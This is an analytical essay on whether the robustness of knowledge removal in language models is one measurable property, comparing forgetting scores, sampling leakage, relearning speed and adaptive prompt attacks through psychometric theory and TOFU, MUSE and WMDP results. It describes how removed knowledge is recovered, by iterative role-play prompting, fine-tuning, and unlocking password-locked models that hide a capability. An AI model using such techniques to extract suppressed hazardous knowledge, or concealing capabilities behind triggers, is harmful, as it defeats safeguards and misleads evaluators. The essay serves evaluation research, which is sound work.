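# Is the Robustness of Knowledge Removal in Language Models One Measurable Construct or Several?

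## Knowledge removal and the four ways of testing it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and much of what the text contains ends up in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An engineer cannot look up a fact among those numbers and delete it, so most unlearning methods train the model a little further in a way intended to make the fact disappear. Researchers test whether it has disappeared in four main ways: they score the model on ordinary questions, sample many answers to the same question, measure how fast the model relearns the fact, and attack the model with prompts that they adjust based on its responses.

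### What unlearning is for

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and traces the demand for unlearning to worries about personal data, copyrighted text and knowledge that helps people do harm. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. On copyright, *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

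Hazardous knowledge is a different case, since no data owner is asking for its removal. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can often get around a refusal with a well-chosen prompt. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearning is safer, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply it even if an attacker gets past its refusals. This argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

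Whether knowledge must be eliminated or only suppressed may depend on the purpose of removing it. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods meant to eliminate knowledge from methods meant only to keep it out of the model's answers. They suggest that data-protection law may require elimination, while suppression may be enough for a filter for harmful knowledge. It seems doubtful that suppression is enough when a model's weights are public, since anyone who downloads the model can train it again.

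### The forget set and the retain model

The knowledge target is the facts or skill that someone wants removed. The forget set is the data or questions that represent the target, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. A retain model is a reference model trained without the forget set, and it serves as the standard of success. Ren and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as finding, among the output distributions p that a method can reach, the one with the smallest distance D(p, p\*) from the retain model's distribution p\*. By this definition, an unlearned model should do as badly as the retain model on the forget set, but no worse, and should match it on everything else.

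Training the retain model and using it instead is prohibitively expensive for a deployed system, and deletion requests keep coming. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot pool them and would have to retrain twice. Some training schemes split the data into parts and save checkpoints, so that retraining can restart from a point before the data to be deleted came in, but a developer has to adopt them before training begins. Outside auditors usually cannot retrain at all, as Qiu and colleagues note, because they have no access to the proprietary data. For something like dangerous biology, there may also be no well-defined forget set to leave out.

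Experimenters avoid this problem by working at a smaller scale. They take a finished model, fine-tune it (train it further) on a modest new dataset, and then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same dataset without the forget set. This second copy is the retain model, and it takes little compute to train.

### The methods

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the forget-set answers less likely instead of more likely. It can badly damage the rest of the model, and many later methods are designed to limit that damage. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library and benchmark, defines the methods in a common notation, and the descriptions below follow its definitions. "Activations" are the intermediate values a model computes while processing text.

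| Method | What the further training does |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | Makes forget-set answers less likely while ordinary training continues on the retain set |
| NPO (negative preference optimization) | Makes forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, with a push that fades as they become rare |
| SimNPO | Does the same without reference to the original model, and corrects for the length of the answer |
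| IdkNLL | Teaches the model, by ordinary training, to answer "I don't know" to forget-set questions |
| IdkDPO | Teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer |
| AltPO | Teaches the model to prefer a plausible alternative answer that the model itself has generated |
| UNDIAL | Lowers the original model's score for each token to be forgotten, then trains the model to match the adjusted scores |
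| RMU | Pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds activations on retain-set text near their original values |

The difference between gradient ascent and NPO is easiest to see in the mathematics. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. Gradient ascent minimises log p, which has no floor: the training can go on pushing p towards zero, and distorting the weights, for as long as it runs. The forgetting part of the NPO loss simplifies to

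(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive constant. As p falls towards zero this expression falls towards zero as well and flattens out, so the pressure on the weights eases once the answer has become unlikely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the method, presents it as a remedy for the "catastrophic collapse" of gradient ascent.

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and "I don't know" training and RMU as methods intended to suppress it. They also report growing evidence that the methods intended for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice, so we can infer little from a method's intended effect about what knowledge remains in the model.

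### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of test material. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors from assigned attributes such as birthplace, year of birth and parents' professions, and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from this dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on the dataset raised the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model knew nothing about the authors when it scored 0.36, which suggests how much credit an answer can earn just for having the right form. The task is then to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). Early methods did poorly. For example, when one unlearned model was asked about the literary plans of Raven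 Marais, one of the invented authors, its answer trailed off into "running running running".

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues use real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles published after August 2023. They check whether the unlearned model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that they were in the training data. For developers, they also check whether the model stays useful and whether the method can handle large forget sets and successive unlearning requests.

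WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, while Dorna and colleagues describe 3,668. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not spread the dangerous knowledge itself. WMDP starts from models already in circulation, for which no retain model exists, so testers compare the score with the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is sound for a model that has never undergone unlearning, but for an unlearned model it assumes that a low score reflects missing knowledge, which is the point in dispute.

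These benchmarks are still standard. In August 2026 *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six methods on TOFU, and *GROM* (2026) compared a new method with NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference on MUSE.

### One birthplace, four tests

One of the 200 invented authors in TOFU is Moshe Ben-David, whose biography gives his birthplace as Tel Aviv and his birth date as 25 May 1930. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then unlearns a forget set that includes Ben-David. Does the model retain his birthplace?

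The simplest test is to ask the model a direct question, such as "Where was Moshe Ben-David born?" The tester either compares the model's most likely answer with the correct one, "Tel Aviv", or measures the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The results over the whole forget set give the benign forgetting score, which measures how badly an unlearned model does on ordinary, unmodified questions about the knowledge target. A high score means good forgetting. Both "Haifa" and "I don't know" count as successes. Counting "I don't know" is a weakness of the test because, as Maini and colleagues point out, a model may abstain whenever a particular person comes up, and abstention does not show that the information is gone.

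In everyday use, chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Sampling leakage is how much removed knowledge appears in the most revealing of k sampled answers. Suppose the unlearned model answers "Haifa" 97 times in 100 and "Tel Aviv" the other three. Its most likely answer is always wrong, so its benign forgetting score is perfect, but the chance of at least one "Tel Aviv" in 128 samples is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98 per cent. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Ben-David, using a question that gave the birthplace and asked for the name. With sampling restricted to the most likely tokens, the most revealing of 128 answers from a model unlearned with NPO was a wrong name, Amos Golan. Without the restriction, "Moshe Ben-David" appeared.

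Some apparent leaks are guesses. Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to invent each name from the place of birth, so a model with no training on Ben-David might still infer Israel from the name and then guess Tel Aviv. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that even a retain model, which was not trained on the forget set, scored 0.17 for leakage across TOFU with one sample and 0.62 with the most revealing of 128, where 1 would mean a correct answer to every question. Luck, inference from the wording and a lenient automatic grader could all contribute to these scores. A correct answer is therefore evidence of surviving knowledge only to the extent that the unlearned model gives it more often than the retain model does.

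Relearning speed is how fast performance on the knowledge target returns when the model is trained a little more. If the new training text contains the birthplace, any model will eventually learn it, so the tester checks whether the unlearned model learns it sooner than the retain model. Dorna and colleagues train both on the forget set for one pass and compare how far their scores move. Another version leaves the answer out of the training text, so that if the model gives the answer again, it did not get it from that text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) took authors' names as the knowledge target and trained the unlearned model either on other facts about the same authors, such as birthplace or occupation, or on similarly worded questions about the names of different authors. To test for Ben-David's birthplace, Tel Aviv, the tester could train on the author's genre and parents' professions,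 or on the birthplaces of authors in the retain set.

An attacker can also try to recover removed knowledge without changing the weights, by revising the prompt. For example, the attacker might ask the model to play an archivist completing a damaged record, notice that the reply mentions a city on the Mediterranean, and rewrite the prompt to ask about that detail. Adaptive-attack recovery is the share of removed knowledge that an attacker regains by adjusting prompts in response to the model's replies.

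The tests require different levels of access to the model: outputs only, internal activations, or weights. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask plainly, sample repeatedly, or try adaptive prompts. Relearning requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service from the model's owner. An attacker with the weights can also tamper with them or with the activations directly.

### One property or several

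The robustness of removal is what psychologists call a construct, a property that people infer from scores like these rather than observe directly. If all four scores reflect the same construct, a developer could run the easiest test and trust its ranking of removal methods. If they do not, a model can seem to have lost the knowledge when asked ordinary questions and still reveal a birthplace, or a step in making a pathogen, when asked differently.

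Published evidence is mixed on whether one test of robustness can predict the results of others. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) concluded that robustness to adversarial prompts "is an orthogonal metric to established ones", meaning that forgetting scores and relearning behaviour do not reliably predict what an attacker will recover. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eleven attacks on 65 models with unlearned biology knowledge. They found that resistance "lies on a low-dimensional robustness subspace", so that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in how well the attacks succeed. If Rybak and colleagues are right, evaluators have to test for adaptive attack separately, however good the other scores are. If the finding of Che and colleagues extends to all four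 measures, a few well-chosen tests could replace many. It therefore remains open whether robust removal is one property, several, or only a name for an average of scores that no single property underlies.

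## What it would mean for robust removal to be one construct

Psychologists, who have to infer anxiety and intelligence from test scores, have spent decades arguing about when several tests measure one thing.

### Constructs and indicators

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An indicator is an observed score used as evidence of a construct. For unlearning, the attribute is the robustness of removal in a language model, and the four test scores are its proposed indicators.

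Cronbach and Meehl considered cases where no single observation can settle what a test measures. In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) X might measure proneness to anxiety or, just as plausibly, academic ambition. Correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale would support the anxiety interpretation, while near-zero correlations with social class and vocational aims would count against ambition.

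A construct's "nomological network" is the set of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs, and on this view the construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two quite differently, because one theory covers both. The network for robust removal has only a few plausible laws so far, for instance that a model without the knowledge should relearn it no faster than a model that never had it. Much of the rest is guesswork, so the meaning of "robust" is still imprecise.

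Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because mercury expands as it gets hotter, whatever else its readings correlate with. They argue that validity research should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

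For unlearning, the two views recommend different experiments. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would run many tests on many unlearned models and see whether the correlations fit the theory. A follower of Borsboom and colleagues would vary the amount of stored knowledge and see whether the scores change with it. For example, an experimenter could train three models on none, half and all of the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, then train all three not to output those facts. If relearning speed varied with the amount of stored knowledge while the benign forgetting score stayed the same, then of the two, only relearning speed would be a valid measure of stored knowledge in these models.

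The causal standard seems better here, because correlations between scores can easily come from something other than the property of interest. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined benchmark results for many language models and found that the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models did better on most tasks, so the scores rose together. The strength of the unlearning training could have the same effect among unlearned models. If training any method for longer improves all four scores, the scores will correlate across models even if each measures something different.

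### A common cause, several causes or an index

In reflective measurement, the construct causes its indicators. For example, if three thermometers are in a bath, the water's temperature causes all three readings, so they rise and fall together, and removing one thermometer does not change what the others measure.

The cost of a weekly shop, by contrast, is the sum of the prices of bread, milk, soap and the other items on the list. The total does not cause the price of milk, and the price of milk can fall while the price of bread rises. If the shopper takes milk off the list, the total becomes the cost of a different set of goods. This is formative measurement, in which the indicators make up the construct.

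Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, point out that "formative" covers two different relations. Divorce, a new job and a move to a new home are *causal* indicators of exposure to stress, because they cause stress, which is a real condition with other causes too. The prices in a shopping basket are *composite* indicators, because the total is just their weighted sum. The four unlearning scores can hardly be causal indicators, since recording the result of an attack does not change how robust the model is, so if they are formative at all, they form a composite.

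So there are three possible answers to the question of whether robust removal is one construct:

- **A common cause.** One property of the model, perhaps the amount of knowledge left in its weights, drives all four scores.
- **Several correlated causes.** Two or more properties drive the scores. One might be the amount of knowledge left, and another the model's reluctance to state it. Models with more of one tend to have more of the other.
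- **A composite index.** "Robustness" is a name for some weighted combination of the scores, and the scores define it.

Bollen and Bauldry recommend distinguishing effect indicators from other indicators by imagining a change in the construct and asking whether all the indicators would change with it. If a developer could delete Moshe Ben-David's birthplace from the weights entirely, all four scores should improve, which favours a common cause. If the developer instead only teaches the model to refuse questions about Ben-David, the benign forgetting score improves just as much, but relearning speed may hardly change. The benign forgetting score must therefore have at least one cause that relearning speed lacks. The two scores could still share a cause, but this difference limits how closely they can agree.

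Each answer can also be judged by the correlations it predicts. If the scores have a common cause and are all coded so that higher means more robust, all six pairs should correlate positively. The scores should also be uncorrelated among models with the same value of the underlying property, a stricter prediction that Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden call local independence in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). If the benign forgetting and relearning speed scores correlated 0.8 and 0.5 with the property, they would correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with each other across all models, but not at all among equally robust models.

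If robustness has several correlated causes, its measures should form clusters. For example, if reluctance drives the benign forgetting score and sampling leakage, while the amount of stored knowledge drives relearning speed, then the benign forgetting score should correlate more strongly with sampling leakage than with relearning speed. Correlations between clusters would still be above zero because the causes are correlated. Psychologists use the term convergent validity when measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity when measures of different constructs agree less.

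A composite predicts nothing about correlations. Write F for the benign forgetting score, L for resistance to sampling leakage, S for slowness of relearning and A for resistance to adaptive attack. The index is

R = w₁F + w₂L + w₃S + w₄A,

where the w's are weights that someone chooses. This equation is a definition. It holds if the four scores correlate perfectly, if they are unrelated, and if F goes up whenever S goes down, so no set of scores could count against it.

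Correlations near zero therefore count against a common cause, though not decisively. Cronbach and Meehl note that a second attribute can hide a common cause if it raises one score and lowers another. They also note that when an expected correlation fails to appear, either test or the idea of the construct may be at fault, and the correlation alone cannot show which. High correlations are compatible with all three answers. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, explains that a shared testing method, or indicators that influence each other directly, can produce much the same pattern as a common cause. Good statistical fit cannot establish the direction of causation. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* reports an example. The index counts words in six categories, and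 the data could not show whether the six counts are signs of one attribute or components combined into an index.

A composite is a legitimate kind of measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2 per cent defined what they measured as a composite of parts and 36.5 per cent as a single whole. (The parts of a composite in this looser sense can still share a cause.) But the weights are hard to justify. Bollen and Bauldry observe that the best weights for a composite can change with the outcome it is supposed to predict. A company that offers its model only through a chatbot might give relearning speed a weight of zero, while a company that publishes its model's parameters might give it most of the total weight. Both could call their composite "robustness" and rank the same two models in opposite orders.

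### Three meanings of "removed"

Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test measures aggressiveness, because one takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and the other includes repressed hostility. Researchers who ask whether knowledge has been removed could disagree for the same reason, because "removed" can mean at least three things.

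**Robust removal could mean that the model no longer stores the knowledge.** This is the most natural meaning and the hardest to make precise. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model also learns patterns across many documents, so leaving one document out of the training data may not keep out a pattern that other documents share.

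A removed fact may also be deducible from facts that remain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a definition that would settle whether this model still stores the fact. Let K be the set of facts that the model held before unlearning, U the set that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules of inference. The removal of a fact k is "deep" only if k does not follow from the remaining facts, K without U, by the rules in R. If the model has lost k but keeps facts that imply it, the removal is "superficial". *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adopts a similar standard and criticises TOFU and MUSE for not checking whether related knowledge can reconstruct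 the target. The standard is strict, and whether a removal meets it depends on R. If R is broad enough, a developer might have to remove many facts about geology to meet the standard for one fact about Mount Fuji.

**The knowledge is stored, but a given tester cannot reach it.** *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines the relevant terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it performs the task well on a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a person who does not know which prompt would bring it out. A claim that knowledge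 has been removed in this sense can therefore be true or false only if it names a tester.

**The model is indistinguishable from a retain model.** Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, call this "strong unlearning". It concerns the model's whole behaviour rather than one fact, and neither it nor erasure guarantees the other. A retain model may still produce the fact. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records. A user then types in that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people. A model that has lost the fact may also remain distinguishable from a retain model. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an adversary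 who cannot retrieve any knowledge may still be able to infer what the developer unlearned, which may itself be a leak for someone who asked a company to delete their data.

If a fact has been deeply erased, no tester can recover it without supplying it. This is the only safe inference from one of the three meanings to another.

### Four imagined models

Four imagined models, each of which is supposed to have lost Ben-David's birthplace, show how the four measures relate to these meanings.

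The **refusing model** declines every question about Ben-David. Its developer trained it only to refuse, so "Tel Aviv" is still stored and the right prompt will extract it.

The **password model** answers "Tel Aviv" when a certain string appears in the prompt. Otherwise it answers like a model that never read the biography. Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this kind by training a strong model to imitate a weaker one whenever the password was absent. They tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one locked skill could also unlock another that had a different password. So in the imagined model, someone who can only send prompts and doesn't know the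 password can't recover the birthplace, but someone who can fine-tune the model can do so easily.

The **damaged model** has undergone so much gradient ascent that it has lost both the birthplace and the ability to write a sensible sentence about Ben-David. Anyone who asks about him gets one word repeated over and over, and can guess that a deletion took place. Unlearning can also leave subtler traces. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that they are detectable in a model's outputs and activations, even when the prompt is unrelated to the forget set. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared activations on three groups of TOFU data: the forget set, the retain set and unseen data. All three came from the same source, and their activations looked alike before unlearning. Afterwards, activations on the retain set and unseen data were still close together, but those on the forget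 set had moved far away. A model that had never seen the forget set should have had similar activations on it and the unseen data.

The **inferring retain model** never saw Ben-David's biography, but suppose its training data mention that his twin sister was born in Tel Aviv. When someone asks for his birthplace, the model infers it from hers.

The table gives the expected result for each measure. The refusing, password and damaged models are compared with a retain model that cannot infer the birthplace.

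| Imagined model | Benign forgetting score | Sampling leakage | Relearning speed | Adaptive-attack recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | High | Low if refusals are consistent; grows with k if they sometimes lapse | Fast | High |
| Password | High | No more than the retain model | Fast | Almost none without the password, complete with it |
| Damaged | High | None, not even lucky guesses | No faster than the retain model, and perhaps slower | None |
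| Inferring retain | Low | High | Nothing to relearn, since the answer is right from the start | High |

For the refusing, password and damaged models, at least, no measure could replace the others. All three have the same benign forgetting score, although only the damaged model has lost the fact. Relearning speed distinguishes the damaged model from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Adaptive attack does, because persistent attempts overcome a refusal but not a good password.

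The damaged model gets the best possible score on all four measures, even though its behaviour reveals the deletion. A tester who defines removal as indistinguishability from the retain model would have to fail a model for doing *worse* than the retain model, but doing worse improves the raw scores. The inferring retain model has very poor raw scores, but they match a retain model's perfectly because it is one. Whether it should pass depends on the purpose of the removal. If Ben-David were a real person whose data the developer had to delete, it arguably should pass, since his biography had no influence on the weights. If the fact were a step in making a pathogen, it should fail, because the user still gets the answer.

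Imagined cases show which patterns are possible but not how common they are. Most real unlearned models may resemble the refusing model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that minimal fine-tuning easily restores the original behaviour of models that appear to have forgotten. If so, real models would differ mainly in how firmly they suppress the knowledge, and the four scores might well correlate as if one property lay behind them. Adding a dozen password models and a dozen damaged ones to the sample would lower the correlations. Writing about people, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a latent variable of this kind describes how the members of a population differ, and does not by itself describe what goes on inside any one of them. A single factor in a study of unlearned models would likewise be a finding about the collection of models studied.

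### Is robustness always relative to access?

The password model suggests a more general argument against a single construct:

1. To call a removal robust is to say that testers of some kind cannot recover the knowledge.
2. Testers differ in their access level.
3. The same model can withstand testers with one access level and fail against testers with another.
4. So no removal is robust in itself, but only relative to an access level.
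5. Robustness relative to one access level is a different property from robustness relative to another.
6. Relearning tests change the weights, while the other three measures need only outputs. So the four measures do not measure one property.

Someone who takes "removed" to mean "erased" can reject the first premise, because a fact is either in the weights or not, whoever is asking. The objection is fair, but it is about storage rather than robustness, and it doesn't explain how the four scores relate to storage.

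The third premise is hard to deny. Access can include things outside the model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents a data-extraction attack on models retrained from scratch without the target data, in which testers can also query the model from before the deletion. Some attacks can defeat any model. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that bypass words and directly adjust the model's numerical inputs until it produces the desired answer. One group of researchers found that such an attack can make a model produce knowledge it has never seen. The attack is then supplying the information, much like the dictionary in the translator's prompt, and even a retain model would fail the test. Testers therefore need to set an upper limit on access as well as label its level.

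The weak step is the fifth premise. A sea wall may keep out a two-metre tide and fail against a four-metre one, but its height explains both results. Robustness to prompts and robustness to fine-tuning could likewise both depend on how much knowledge is left in the weights. The argument from access levels shows that anyone claiming robustness has to specify an access level, but not that the measures lack a common cause.

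A taller sea wall does at least as well as a shorter one against every tide. Likewise, if a single property governed robustness at every access level, a model that did better than another against prompts should never do worse against relearning, apart from measurement error. The password model does better against prompts, but worse against relearning, than a model that has lost nine-tenths of the facts about Ben-David but reveals the rest under persistent questioning. A single property could not produce that reversal, so frequent reversals of this kind among real models would be evidence of at least two causes.

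Consistent rankings would be weaker evidence for a common cause than they might seem. An attacker who has the weights can also send prompts, so a model that withstands everything such an attacker could try must also withstand prompts. This overlap alone would produce some agreement between access levels, whatever makes models robust.

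## Forgetting scores on ordinary questions

The benign forgetting score takes the least effort of the four measures, because the tester asks each question only once. But evaluators compute it in at least half a dozen ways, which can give conflicting results for the same answer, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to find out when these scores fail.

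### One wrong answer, six scores

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model where Moshe Ben-David was born. The reference answer is "Moshe Ben-David was born in Tel Aviv", and the model replies "Moshe Ben-David was born in Haifa". For simplicity, we count each word as one token, so the reference has seven.

Some scores use only the model's reply. For others, the tester feeds the model the reference answer one word at a time and records the probability it gives to each correct next word. Suppose the model gives 0.90 each to "Moshe" and "was", 0.05 to "Tel", and 0.95 to each of the other four words. It also gives an average per-word probability of 0.60 to a true paraphrase, "Ben-David's birthplace is Tel Aviv", and 0.80 to the same sentence with "Haifa". The definitions below follow Dorna and colleagues, with the usual length correction applied to the probability.

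| Score | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (recall) | Longest sequence of words that reply and reference share in the same order, divided by the length of the reference | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Probability | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th reference token given the earlier ones | 0.61 |
| Exact memorization | Share of reference tokens that are the model's top choice, given the earlier ones | 6/7 = 0.86 |
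| Extraction strength | 1 − k/n, where k is the fewest opening tokens the tester must supply before the model completes the reference exactly | 1 − 6/7 = 0.14 |
| Truth ratio | p(true) / (p(true) + p(false)), for a true paraphrase and a false sentence of similar form | 0.60/1.40 = 0.43 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of questions on which the model prefers the correct option | 0 out of 1 |

Higher values mean more knowledge seems to remain, so the forgetting score is one minus the value. A single wrong answer has produced values from 0 to 0.86.

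ROUGE can give false answers high scores and correct answers low ones. The false reply scores 0.71 because it copies the form of the reference, while the correct reply "He comes from Tel Aviv" would score 2/7, or 0.29. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 and "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. The lower score is partly due to the software, which apparently treats words as different if their capitalization or punctuation differs. Ignoring both would raise it to 0.5, still well below the score for the Marseille answer. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports both kinds of error on TOFU.

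A probability of 0.61 is weak evidence of partial knowledge, because any fluent model would assign high probability to six of the seven words in an answer to this question. Exact memorization has the same problem. Neither figure means much without the corresponding figure for a retain model, and *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that a developer who had a retain model would not need unlearning.

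Extraction strength works well on this example because the tester has to supply everything up to "Tel" before the model can finish with "Aviv", which almost any model could do. Its weakness is that it requires the exact wording. A model that continues "was born in" with "the city of Tel Aviv" also scores 0.14, although it plainly knows the birthplace.

The truth ratio reduces the effect of predictable words by comparing two sentences of the same form, but the result depends on the false sentence. "Haifa" is harder to reject than "Oslo", given Ben-David's name. A model with no knowledge and no other reason to prefer either city should score about 0.5, so a very low truth ratio is not evidence of ignorance.

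Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on how well the tester writes the wrong options. Singh and colleagues add that it favours models that can no longer write fluently, since picking an option requires no writing. They also found many yes-or-no questions in TOFU, such as whether an author had received international recognition, and a model that guesses will get about half of those right.

Singh and colleagues therefore replaced ROUGE with another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as a judge, which labels each reply correct or incorrect given the question and the reference answer. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts and found it reliable, and all six agreed with one another on 96.7 per cent of them. They also asked each question in many paraphrases, with and without unrelated questions in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model answered every version incorrectly. *Learning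 What to Forget* (2026) has since adopted a version of this protocol.

The stricter scoring changed the methods' scores much more than their ranking. On fill-in-the-blank questions about famous people, NPO's score rose from 22.5 to 55.4, where a higher score means the model forgot less. Yet for the six methods compared, the rank correlation between the old and new scores, calculated from the published figures, is 0.99 on those questions and 0.94 on ordinary questions. A crude score may therefore be good enough to rank methods that differ a lot, even if it badly underestimates how much each model still knows.

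The stricter protocol also revealed knowledge that unlearning had not hidden. On a set of obscure historical facts, it raised measured accuracy by up to 43 per cent for unlearned models and by 31 per cent for the original model.

### Testing the scores on models with known contents

Testing validity by Borsboom and colleagues' standard requires varying the amount of stored knowledge and checking whether the scores change with it. Dorna and colleagues ran a close version of this experiment on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, with 20 of TOFU's invented authors (400 questions) as the knowledge target.

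They trained 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it. The models with the knowledge learned it from the original questions and answers, from paraphrased answers, or from Wikipedia-style biographies. The models without it were trained on data about the other 180 authors, either alone or with false answers to the target questions or biographies of real celebrities. Each pool of 30 combined its three datasets with five learning rates and two lengths of training. With this variety, a score that only detects the format of the training data should do badly.

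The *faithfulness* of a score is the area under its ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random model from the pool with the knowledge scores higher than a random model from the pool without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly would give 1. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, so it put roughly 190 of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order. The truth ratio had an AUC of 0.95, which corresponds to about 45 pairs in the wrong order.

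Dorna and colleagues then checked whether each score gave the same result after the model was changed. They started with about 400 models unlearned by eight methods and dropped those that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness. For each score, they also dropped the models that still had the knowledge according to that score.

The first change was 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight with much less precision. Quantization adds no information, but the rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning made to the weights. For a score m on which higher means more knowledge, stability is

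Q = min(m before / m after, 1).

(The printed formula labels the two values the other way round, which would reward a score for jumping after quantization, contrary to the paper's own explanation.) The second change was one pass of training on the forget set:

R = min(rise in m for the retain model / rise in m for the unlearned model, 1).

If the retain model's extraction strength rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's rises by 0.4, R is 0.5. Dorna and colleagues took the harmonic mean of Q and R, which is low if either is low, and combined the result with faithfulness in the same way.

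Four of their twelve scores come from membership-inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The attacker scores each text and checks whether texts from the forget set score higher than similar texts that were not in the training data. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. LOSS is the average log-probability per token. ZLib divides this by the compressed size of the text to adjust for its complexity. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, usually the bottom 20 per cent, because an unfamiliar text tends to contain a few surprising words. Min-K%++ does the same after standardising each token's log-probability against the model's distribution over possible next tokens.

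For the sentence about Tel Aviv, LOSS is −0.49 and Min-K% is −1.55, which is the average log-probability of "Tel" and one of the words with probability 0.90. If the model had given "Tel" a probability of 0.95, LOSS would have been −0.07 and Min-K% would have been −0.11. Min-K% is therefore much more sensitive than LOSS to the one word that carries the fact.

Qiu and colleagues report that researchers consider membership inference unsuitable for large language models because it usually requires training many extra "shadow" models. These four scores don't require shadow models, but they still need unseen texts that closely resemble the forget set. Dorna and colleagues could make such texts by generating more fictitious authors with TOFU's original prompts, but a company deleting a customer's emails could not easily produce similar unseen ones.

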